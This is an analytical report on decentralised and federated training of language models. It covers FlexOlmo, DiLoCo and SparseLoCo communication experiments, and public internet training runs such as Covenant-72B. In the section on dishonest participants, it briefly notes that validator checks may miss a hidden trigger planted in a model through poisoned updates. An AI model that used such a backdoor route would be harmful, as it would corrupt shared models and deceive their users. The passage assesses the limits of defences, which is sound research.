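Federated averaging combines everyone's contributions into one set of weights, and nobody can remove one afterwards. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo*, a model that keeps the contributions separate. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to some of several parallel blocks of weights, called experts. Ai2 trains a model on public text and gives every data holder a copy. Each holder adds a second expert beside the public one and trains only that expert and its router entry on its own data. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen public model, Ai2 can later combine them all in one model without rounds of synchronisation or access to the data. If a holder withdraws, Ai2 deletes its expert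 and router entry.

The team tested this with seven datasets that were closed or stood in for closed ones, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The average score across the benchmarks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, a gain of 24 per cent. The paper's headline figure is a 41 per cent average relative improvement, which must come from averaging differently. Scores rose most in mathematics, from 8.2 to 48.5. On a test of general knowledge, they rose only from 55.9 to 60.4.

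In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with about twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore caused a fairly small loss of quality. But one team trained all the experts, so the experiment did not show whether independent organisations could do the same.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers works for pre-training but fails for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as tool use. Its solution is to let every holder change its copy of the shared layers and then average the copies. This would weaken the right to withdraw, because a holder's data would have influenced the averaged layers as well as the holder's own expert. Each full-size expert also makes the model bigger, and *FlexMoRE* (2026) tests much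 smaller add-ons instead.

### Who was in charge

| Project | Who designed the model | Who merged the contributions | Who had the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's keyboard | Google | Google | Google |
| Photon | the researchers, from an existing design | the researchers | the researchers |
| US weapons laboratories | Meta | the laboratories | the laboratories |
| FLock | Alibaba | the researchers, acting out a network of validators | the researchers |
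| FlexOlmo | Ai2 | Ai2 | anyone, since Ai2 published the weights |

The laboratories and FLock depended on weights that Meta and Alibaba had released. If companies stopped releasing weights, federations like these would have to build on older models or pay for pre-training themselves. The laboratories also work for the same government agency, so they can agree on a coordinator much more easily than rival companies could. Sani and colleagues suggest that one of the institutions or a trusted third party could run Photon's server. Either arrangement is technically simple, but the institutions would still need to agree on what the operator may do with the model.

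### What leaks, and what protection costs

Model updates contain information about the data used to compute them. McMahan and colleagues give the simple example of a model with a separate weight for every word. If someone never typed "biopsy", the gradient for that word is zero, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the person used. Large neural networks mix the information more, but attackers can search for text that would have produced the same update, or test whether a particular record was in the training data.

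Finished models also reveal some of their training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could complete them. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost exactly, and the combined FlexOlmo model reproduced 0.7 per cent. A model that had never seen the data reproduced 0.1 per cent, by guessing predictable text. *MetaMoE* (2026) points to another leak in FlexOlmo. The router's entry for a dataset starts as the average of numerical summaries of its documents, so sharing the entry reveals roughly what the data is about.

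Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A's update is 5, client B's is 3, and their shared number is 40, the server receives 45 and −37. It can add these to get the correct total, 8, but can't recover either original update. The clients have to exchange extra messages, and they need a way to recover when one drops out and its random numbers no longer cancel. The server also can't catch attackers as FLock does, by inspecting suspicious updates. With only two clients, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

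Differential privacy limits how far any one contribution can move the model and adds random noise, so that the result would look almost the same without that contribution. The noise makes the model less accurate, and stronger guarantees need more of it. Hiding a whole institution takes especially large amounts of noise. One phone among 10,000 equal participants supplies 0.01 per cent of the average, so a little noise can hide it. One hospital among four supplies 25 per cent, so hiding it takes about 2,500 times as much noise. According to Kotevska and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated ways to reduce the loss of accuracy only in controlled settings, and nobody has validated a way to measure how much information shared weights leak in real federations at frontier scale.

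Privacy rules can also limit decentralisation. Clients using Photon can exchange updates directly, but Sani and colleagues note that a central server is the only workable option when privacy rules forbid such exchanges.

### Does keeping the data give its holder any power?

A hospital in a federation can withhold its data from the next round of training, which it couldn't do if it had handed over a copy. This gives it some leverage over future models, especially if its data goes out of date quickly. It has much less leverage over the current model, because it can't remove an update once the server has averaged it, and whoever runs the server has the model.

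A participant's threat to leave is weak when its data is easy to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical model is worth $100 million with data from twenty similar hospitals, $99 million with nineteen and $40 million with none. One hospital that threatens to leave can ask for at most $1 million. All twenty together could ask for up to $60 million, but they would have to organise themselves, and federated learning doesn't do that for them. A hospital with the only large dataset on a rare disease could ask for much more on its own.

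Privacy also makes payment harder. McMahan and colleagues point out that the server doesn't need to know where an update came from and can discard it after use. That protects contributors, but those who want to be paid need a record of what they supplied and what it was worth. FlexOlmo handles this better, because its operator can run the model with and without a given expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles and did about as well as before at most other things. A publisher could use such a comparison to argue for a fee. But Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights, and a publisher that withdrew from such a model could not delete its expert from copies already downloaded.

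None of these experiments observed real data holders bargaining over prices, votes or ownership. Kotevska and colleagues come closest, and their account is discouraging. They report that the researchers who want data and the people who look after it often have different incentives, and that personal relationships affect what gets shared more than official policy does. Keeping data local can make institutions willing to take part, but they would still need a contract to get a share of the model.

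### Is private data what newcomers lack?

Good public text is running short. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised projects may have an advantage in reaching private data, which is far more plentiful and includes conversations, security camera recordings and readings from cars. FlexOlmo's results support a narrower version of this claim, since specialised data helped most with specialised tasks.

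The weapons laboratories are evidence against the stronger claim. Although they have data that no outsider can get and some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, they still started from Meta's model. Their private data made that model more useful to them but did not replace general pre-training. Federated learning projects also use far less hardware than frontier developers have. Photon's largest run used 32 H100 chips, and Ai2 used 512 for three days to train FlexOlmo's public model. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

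The leading companies can also run their own federations, as Google did with its keyboard. A hospital that would never send its records to OpenAI might agree to train OpenAI's model on its own premises, and OpenAI would then benefit from data it could not have bought. Federated learning helps a newcomer only if data holders prefer to work with it, and the incumbent's better starting model gives them a good reason not to.

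Private data looks more valuable for specialised models in medicine, chemistry or law, where a federation could compete without matching frontier models at every task. The size of model updates limits what federations can exchange. A full update for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 280 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and Kotevska and colleagues expect that federations training trillion-parameter models will have to exchange small add-ons or partial updates instead of full sets of weights. To pre-train a frontier model, a federation would have to pool computers as well as data, and find a way to send much less information between them.

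## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

Sending less information between computers usually makes the model they train somewhat worse, and controlled comparisons with constant synchronisation measure by how much.

### What a home connection can carry

Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek v3 would take 5,000 years to train over home connections rests on one formula:

time to synchronise = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

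The factor of 2 is there because each node sends its own gradient and receives the average.

The formula also gives the largest model that a node can synchronise in a given time. In ten minutes, a 60-megabit-per-second home connection carries 36 billion bits. Half of that is for sending, enough for about 560 million 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek v3's size.

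A network can shorten the wait by synchronising less often, sending fewer numbers, or using fewer bits for each number. It can also let the computers keep training while messages travel, or give each computer only part of the model.

### DiLoCo: many steps alone, then one together

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) adapted federated averaging to language models. Each node still trains alone for a fixed number of batches, but uses AdamW, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The nodes then average their pseudo-gradients (old weights minus new ones) and use the result to change the shared weights, a step called the outer update. Every node starts the next round from these new weights.

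Federated averaging would simply move the shared weights to the nodes' average. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total of past updates in which older ones gradually fade:

momentum = β × old momentum + average pseudo-gradient

new weights = old weights − α × (average pseudo-gradient + β × momentum)

Here β sets how slowly old updates fade, and α is the size of the outer step. Suppose a shared weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so federated averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If the old momentum is 0.05, β is 0.9 and α is 0.7, the new momentum is 0.125 and DiLoCo sets the weight to about 0.87. DiLoCo lowers the weight further because earlier rounds also lowered it.

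Momentum clearly improves DiLoCo's performance. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million parameters on eight nodes that exchanged updates every 15 batches. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Constant synchronisation reached 2.69. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so 2.69 and 2.76 correspond to perplexities of about 14.7 and 15.8.

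In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, training on eight nodes worked as well as training with constant synchronisation, while communicating 500 times less. In later experiments, researchers tuned both methods at several model sizes and usually found that training with less communication performed slightly worse.

### How the cost changes with model size and number of nodes

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this cost for seven model sizes between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They used one, two, four or eight nodes, which exchanged updates every 30 batches, and searched for the best training settings in each case. They then used the patterns they had found to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained on up to four nodes. These are some of their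 losses:

| Parameters | Constant synchronisation | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

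The increase in loss from synchronising less often grows with the number of nodes and shrinks as the model gets larger. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with constant synchronisation for the smallest model, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two nodes, DiLoCo's loss was slightly lower from 2.4 billion parameters upwards.

This is encouraging for decentralised training, since frontier models are much larger. However, the gap with four nodes stopped shrinking. It was 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 4 billion and 0.29 at 10 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them.

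DiLoCo with a single node saves no communication, yet it beat ordinary training at every model size. Its outer momentum therefore improves training by itself, and a company with one data centre can use it too. This makes DiLoCo on one node a fairer baseline than ordinary training for judging DiLoCo on eight. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight nodes did 1.5 per cent worse than one.

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does, so a network can use more chips at once and finish sooner.

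### From eight nodes to ten thousand

A difference of 1 or 2 per cent in loss sounds small, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that making up the difference takes a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their DiLoCo results, in which N is the number of parameters and M is the number of nodes:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

According to this formula, using eight nodes raises the loss by about 2.4 per cent compared with one. A model would need about 1.28 times as many parameters to cancel that out. Charles and colleagues give every model 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger model also gets 1.28 times as much text, and training it takes about 1.6 times (1.28²) as much computing. Epoch AI, using the same paper, estimates 1.5 times.

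Epoch AI extends this figure to 10,000 nodes and estimates a penalty of about six times. This matches a rule in which every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computing required by 1.5, which would give a penalty of 1.5 at 8 nodes, 2.25 at 64, 3.4 at 512, 5.1 at 4,096 and about 6 at 10,000.

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it is very uncertain because it goes 1,250 times beyond the largest number of nodes that Charles and colleagues tested. Small differences in the starting point also affect the result, and the formula above gives a roughly ninefold penalty at 10,000 nodes.

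The shape of the curve is also unknown. Charles and colleagues tested how well four kinds of formula predicted the results for their 2.4-billion-parameter models. The simple one above did worst. The best had the number of nodes in the exponent of N, so its penalty would grow much faster and become implausibly large long before 10,000 nodes. Formulas that fit fairly well up to eight nodes can give very different predictions for thousands.

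Sarfi and colleagues tested DiLoCo with more nodes and longer gaps between exchanges, and their results are less favourable. These are the losses for their 512-million-parameter model, which reached 2.69 with constant synchronisation:

| Batches between exchanges | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |

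If loss depends on model size here as it did for Charles and colleagues, a loss of 2.93 with only 32 nodes amounts to wasting about five sixths of the computing. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and models. Sarfi and colleagues' runs were also short. With eight nodes and 50 batches between exchanges, the nodes synchronised only about 49 times per run, which left little opportunity to correct drift. A long run of a large model would probably do better.

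A network of ten thousand computers can also train with fewer than ten thousand copies of the model, because a single node can be a whole data centre. A network of 50 university clusters would be much closer to the conditions researchers have tested than a network of home computers.

### Fewer numbers, with fewer bits

DiLoCo alone doesn't reduce communication enough for training over home connections. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, training a 671-billion-parameter model with constant synchronisation required links of 324 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. Synchronising every 300 batches reduced this to 1.7 gigabits per second, which is still 28 times the typical home upload speed.

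Nodes can make each message smaller by quantisation, which means rounding the numbers so that they take fewer bits. With two bits per number, a node sorts the numbers into four bands, replaces each number with the average of its band, and sends the two-bit codes with a short table of the four averages. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests, two bits gave the same loss as 32 bits, 2.70. One bit was too few and gave a loss of 4.79.

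Nodes can also leave most of the numbers out. Sarfi and colleagues' method, SparseLoCo, sends only the largest values in the pseudo-gradient and stores the rest in a buffer for later rounds. This is known as error feedback. In each round, every node does the following:

buffer = β × old buffer + pseudo-gradient

message = the k largest values in the buffer, rounded to two bits

buffer left for the next round = buffer − message

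The nodes then average the messages and update the shared weights:

new weights = old weights − α × average message

Suppose a model has four weights, a node may send one value per round, and β is 0.95. In the first round the pseudo-gradient is 0.50, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05. Ignoring rounding, the node sends 0.50 and keeps the other three values in its buffer. In the second round the pseudo-gradient for the second weight is 0.15, so its buffer total becomes 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.34. If that is now the largest value, the node sends it, so small changes to a weight are eventually sent if they keep the same direction.

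The buffer replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues kept the ordinary momentum and sent only the largest values, quality fell sharply. They suspect the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent.

To save space, SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the settings for a public run with a 72-billion-parameter model, in which each node sent 64 values from every block. Each value needs 12 bits to give its position, because 2¹² is 4,096, and two bits for its size. The saving compared with sending every value at 32 bits is:

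(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The nodes in that run exchanged compressed messages every 30 batches, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent a full 32-bit gradient after every batch. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, compression of this kind would cut one upload over a home connection from about four days to 41 minutes. But in this system each node also downloads the messages of every other node whose work counts in that round. Each message would be about 18 gigabytes, so with 1,000 contributors a node would download about 18 terabytes per round. A very large network would need somebody to add up the messages before nodes download them, or a different way of organising the exchange.

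Sending so few values works less well the longer the nodes train alone. With eight nodes and 15 batches between exchanges, sending 64 values per block gave the 512-million-parameter model a loss of 2.74, better than DiLoCo's 2.76. Sending 128 gave 2.70, almost the same as constant synchronisation. With 50 batches between exchanges, 64 values gave 2.89, worse than DiLoCo's 2.81, and the best result, 2.78, required at least 512 values per block. More changes accumulate over a longer stretch, so the nodes have to send more each time. The savings from sending less often and from sending less each time therefore don't simply multiply.

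Sarfi and colleagues' largest controlled test used a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 16 nodes, with 256 values per block and 50 batches between exchanges. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for constant synchronisation. Two of the paper's four authors work for Covenant AI, the company that ran Covenant-72B, but the paper reports settings where their method does worse as well as those where it does better.

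### Sending while training

In plain DiLoCo, every node stops training to send its whole update at once, and the connection is then idle until the next exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different time. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few batches later.

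Streaming spreads the same amount of data over more time, so a slower connection is enough. Sarfi and colleagues combined it with SparseLoCo and divided a model of about 1 billion parameters into three fragments. The largest message shrank from 35 to 12 megabytes, and the loss stayed at 2.51. Epoch AI estimates that streaming, infrequent exchanges and four-bit numbers together reduce the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold.

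### Splitting the model itself

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every node must hold a complete copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips per participant, far more than a home computer has. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part by giving each node only a few consecutive layers. The first node passes its results, called activations, to the second, and so on. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the chain and every node updates its own layers.

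The nodes now have to communicate for every small portion of a batch, but this takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models. Doubling a model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers, doubles the size of the activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. Suppose a node spends one second computing and one second sending. At four times the width, with the same chips and connection, it would spend 16 seconds computing and four sending. Epoch AI cites this "square-cube law" from a 2023 paper on SWARM, an earlier system for training over unreliable computers.

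Activations are still too large for many home connections. Pluralis shrinks them with subspace networks, which are trained so that their activations vary only along a small set of directions that all the nodes know in advance. If an activation has 4,096 values but can vary along only 40 directions, a node can send 40 coordinates, and the next node can rebuild all 4,096 values from them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026), which describes Pluralis's training system, reports a reduction of about a hundredfold. At that rate, a 300-megabit message that would take five seconds to upload from a typical home would take a twentieth of a second.

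This compression limits what the layers can pass to one another, so it could make the model less capable. Pluralis has used it to train models of about 8 billion parameters, including the public run Pluralis-8B, but these models are far too small to show whether it would make frontier models less capable.

### Computers that fail or fall behind

In conventional training, one broken chip can stop all the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting groups of chips, called learners, train independently. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the model from the learners that are ready, waits briefly for others, and merges what it has. A learner that breaks down can copy the current weights when it returns.

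Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested this with simulated chip failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 per cent of its machine time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips and 27 per cent for one that had to stop for every failure.

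They also trained a real 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, removing computing power to match the simulated failures. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventional model trained without failures. In the simulation Douillard describes, the bandwidth needed to connect eight data centres fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

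Waiting for slower computers improved the model's average image score. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. The score was 25.7 when the syncer went ahead as soon as any one learner was ready, and 37.6 when it waited for all eight. A short wait raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Decoupled DiLoCo also made good use of computers that were available only part of the time. With four times as many chips for half of the training work, the run took 62 per cent of its normal time, compared with 80 per cent for conventional training. This would suit volunteers who lend their machines overnight. But Google owned all the hardware in these tests, and the team ran the syncer on machines chosen for their reliability.

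Breakdowns cause more trouble when each node holds only part of the model, because a missing node interrupts the chain. In SWARM, a node that gets no answer sends its activations to another node with the same layers. But if a node fails while gradients are travelling back, the network has to repeat the whole pass. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, designed a system that replaces only the missing node and keeps the finished work on either side of it. They tested it with models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters, using computers in ten locations. It took up to 45 per cent less time than SWARM. Both systems are decentralised, so the comparison does not show how far either was behind a data centre.

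In Avraham and colleagues' experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, training quality held up when some computers were ten times faster than others. It deteriorated when fewer than about 85 per cent of the nodes holding the same layers took part in averaging their weights, and it recovered once the system removed the failing nodes. A network with many unreliable nodes can therefore work, but it has to detect quickly which ones have dropped out.

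### Participants who cheat

A broken node sends nothing, but a dishonest participant can send a harmful update or collect a reward for work they haven't done. Averaging the updates offers little protection. If 19 nodes send an update of 0.1 for some weight and one sends −10, the average is about −0.4, and the weight moves the wrong way.

Covenant-72B's system limits this by scaling each contribution according to the typical size of all contributions. If it scaled the rogue update down to −0.1, the average would be 0.09. To have much effect, an attacker would then need many accounts, or updates of normal size that do damage in a less obvious way.

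The system also tests contributions with a program called Gauntlet. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying one node's update, first with text assigned to that node for training and then with other text. An honest node's update should reduce the loss more on the assigned text. If it reduces the loss more on the other text, the node has probably copied somebody else's work, and the validator gives it a negative score. To save computing, the validator tests only some of the nodes in each round and keeps a running ranking.

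These checks can catch lazy participants and crude sabotage. They are less likely to catch a hidden instruction that affects the model only when a rare phrase appears, because a small sample of ordinary text won't contain the phrase. Lidin and colleagues describe the checks but do not report a controlled experiment in which some participants tried to evade them. FLock's validators stopped an attacker almost every time, but this was only during fine-tuning on a single cluster.

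Checking a node's work is harder when each node holds only some of the model's layers. A validator can't apply one node's activations to the model and see whether the loss improves. It could repeat some of the node's calculations, but if it repeats 5 per cent of them at random, it will miss 95 per cent of isolated false results. Agora relies partly on a central gatekeeper, which verifies that each participant is running the approved software before admitting it. Blagoev and colleagues' experiments cover nodes that crash but not nodes that deliberately return false results.

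Epoch AI does not expect trust problems to ultimately prevent large decentralised training runs. That may be right for a network of known universities, which could use contracts and exclude anyone who cheats. For a network open to strangers, this expectation is mostly a judgement about future engineering, because researchers have published much less evidence on dishonest nodes than on slow connections.

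### How far the results reach

The largest controlled comparisons used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model. Training Google's 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest models at the end of 2025 had taken roughly 20,000 times as much, according to Epoch AI's figures. Controlled experiments are unlikely to close this gap, because someone would have to pay to train a frontier model twice.

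Most of the comparisons also stop at the end of pre-training. They measure loss or scores on simple tests, and small models' test scores are erratic. In Sarfi and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter experiment, the model trained with DiLoCo had a higher loss than the one trained with constant synchronisation but answered more questions correctly on one science test (60.5 per cent against 58.4 per cent). Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that Decoupled DiLoCo does not hinder post-training, but they compared it with conventional training only in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

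Nodes in these experiments usually trained on random shares of the same public text. Sarfi and colleagues leave out techniques for handling data that differs between nodes, which they consider unnecessary when everyone's text is similar. A network that combined cheap computers with private hospital records or company archives would face client drift as well as slow connections. DiLoCo coped well with differences between nodes' data in its original experiments, but all of that data was web text.

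## Public training runs over the internet

In a public run, the computers belong to strangers, who can disconnect them at any time. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes an early example. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), volunteers with consumer hardware finished the job in 22 days, while a standard server with eight V100 chips would have taken more than three months. The organisers approved every participant and assumed that everyone's calculations were correct.

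Four start-ups organised the main runs since then: Prime Intellect (the INTELLECT models), Nous Research (Consilience), Covenant AI and Pluralis.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware per node | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 nodes | 8 H100 chips | approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | – | more than 800 nodes | mixed | open |
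| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | – | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | began September 2025, published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | 8 B200 chips | open |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, about 60 at a time | consumer or workstation card | open |

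"Open" here means permissionless, meaning that participants needed good enough hardware but did not have to be approved by name. The Consilience figures describe the version that Lidin and colleagues tested while Nous Research was still training the model.

### How much computing the runs used

The amount of computing in a pre-training run follows from the size of the model and the length of the text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. For Covenant-72B this gives:

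6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about sixteen times as much as Pluralis-8B, but only about a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 took.

The token count for Covenant-72B is an estimate, because participants sent only their updates and the organisers could not see exactly how much text each had processed. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the run, says the team calculated it from the number of active participants and the expected speed of their machines, with a correction for failed uploads. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published allow a rough check. Each node processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per batch and 30 batches per round. With an average of 16.9 nodes over 6,190 rounds, that comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The official figure is a little lower, so it doesn't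 look inflated.

### Covenant-72B: a few powerful servers

Covenant AI trained its model through Templar, a network that uses the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate participants and pay them. Anyone could join without permission, but Covenant AI said participants needed at least eight B200 chips, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive. This limited the run to people who could buy or rent a data-centre server.

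The system merged at most 20 nodes' updates in each round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted an update and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run by their blockchain identity numbers. They call this a lower bound because a number can change owners. But if some operators held several numbers, there could have been fewer than 70 independent owners.

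Participants could come and go without stopping the run, but their number affected training. Developers normally shrink the step size over the course of training, on a schedule based on how many tokens they expect to process. Fewer nodes took part than the schedule assumed, so the team extended it by holding the step size constant for 13,500 batches in the middle of training. Later the loss stopped improving, and the team fixed this by making the outer updates about a third smaller. Early in the run, the validators, which check participants' work, sometimes ran out of memory, and some participants then lost sync with the shared model. The network could replace a missing node automatically, but engineers still had to monitor and adjust the training.

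Each round consisted of 20 minutes of local training followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication and merging. The nodes therefore spent this share of their time training:

20 minutes ÷ (20 minutes + 70 seconds) ≈ 94.5 per cent

INTELLECT-1 spent about 82 per cent of its time training, with 38 minutes of training followed by 8.3 minutes of communication. Covenant's result is a large improvement on this, because its model was seven times larger and its nodes exchanged updates after every 30 batches instead of every 100.

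However, the 94.5 per cent figure measures how busy a node was, not how much of its work ended up in the model. On average, the system left out 7.5 of the 24.4 submissions in each round, or 31 per cent. Some of the nodes left out may have been copying others or doing very little work. The organisers also kept a few more nodes than they needed, so that a spare could immediately replace any that dropped out. If every active node trained for the full 20 minutes, only about two thirds of the network's machine time contributed to the model.

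In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, fast enough to train the whole model in about six days. The run's batch sizes and round times imply an average speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a thirteenth of that estimate. At 21 minutes each, the 6,190 rounds take about 91 days. Epoch AI's figure may describe the chips' peak speed, but it is too high for their average speed in this run.

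### A connection speed that does not fit

Lidin and colleagues say that a node needed at most 500 megabits per second to download and 110 megabits per second to upload. These speeds are too slow for the amount of data involved. If a node sends one value in 64, at 14 bits per value, each update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, or 16 gigabits.

With 20 nodes, each has to upload one update and download 19:

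- upload: 16 gigabits ÷ 110 megabits per second ≈ 2.4 minutes
- download: 19 × 16 gigabits ÷ 500 megabits per second ≈ 10 minutes

Together these take more than 12 minutes rather than 70 seconds. At that connection speed, the nodes would have trained for only about 60 per cent of the time.

The figures would nearly fit if the speeds were eight times higher than stated. The unit may be meant to be megabytes, since a byte is eight bits, or the limit may apply to each of a node's eight chips. A node could then download 4 gigabits per second, and the exchange would take about a minute and a half. The paper's figure for an earlier model with 8 billion parameters has the same problem. The paper gives 12 seconds for that exchange, but it would take about a minute at the stated speeds and with the same compression.

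Lidin and colleagues do not say which reading is right. The discrepancy matters because they describe the links as ordinary internet connections, and a connection of 4 gigabits per second is common in a data centre but rare in a home. If the links were that fast, the run could still have worked as described, since participants already needed data-centre chips, but it would be weaker evidence about training over ordinary connections.

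### How good was Covenant-72B?

Lidin and colleagues ran the finished model and five others through the same seven tests. Four of the tests are shown here, scored as the percentage of correct answers. ARC-Challenge covers school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. MMLU covers many subjects and gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP figures are calculated using the same rule as before.

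| Model | Training | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | internet | 6 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (40B) | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 41.7 |
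| Llama 2 70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two, and it was usually close on the others. It used slightly less computing power than K2 and just over half as much as Llama 2 70B. This is good evidence that communicating so little over the internet did not ruin the model.

The comparison is weaker evidence about how much the method reduces quality, because the three models were trained on different text. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from the last stretch of training, when the team switched from ordinary web pages to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This mixture made up little more than 1 per cent of the tokens, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before the switch, Covenant-72B scored below both K2 and Llama 2 70B on that test. Lidin and colleagues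 acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled and attribute most of the remaining differences to data and training choices. That is plausible, but it applies to the tests where their model scored higher as well as to those where it scored lower.

The other two internet-trained models did much worse, though each was trained on about a trillion tokens. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU and scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using almost five times as much computing. Nous Research had not finished training it, which may partly explain its low scores. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than Llama 2 7B on every test, though it used about 30 per cent less computing.

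Covenant AI also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on another 14.8 billion tokens, offline and without the network of participants. It scored 64.7 on a test of following instructions, against 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for Llama 2 70B's. K2's chat version was clearly better at school mathematics problems, scoring 79.0 against 63.9, and it also scored higher on a harder version of MMLU, with 45.4 against 40.9.

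### Pluralis-8B: many small machines

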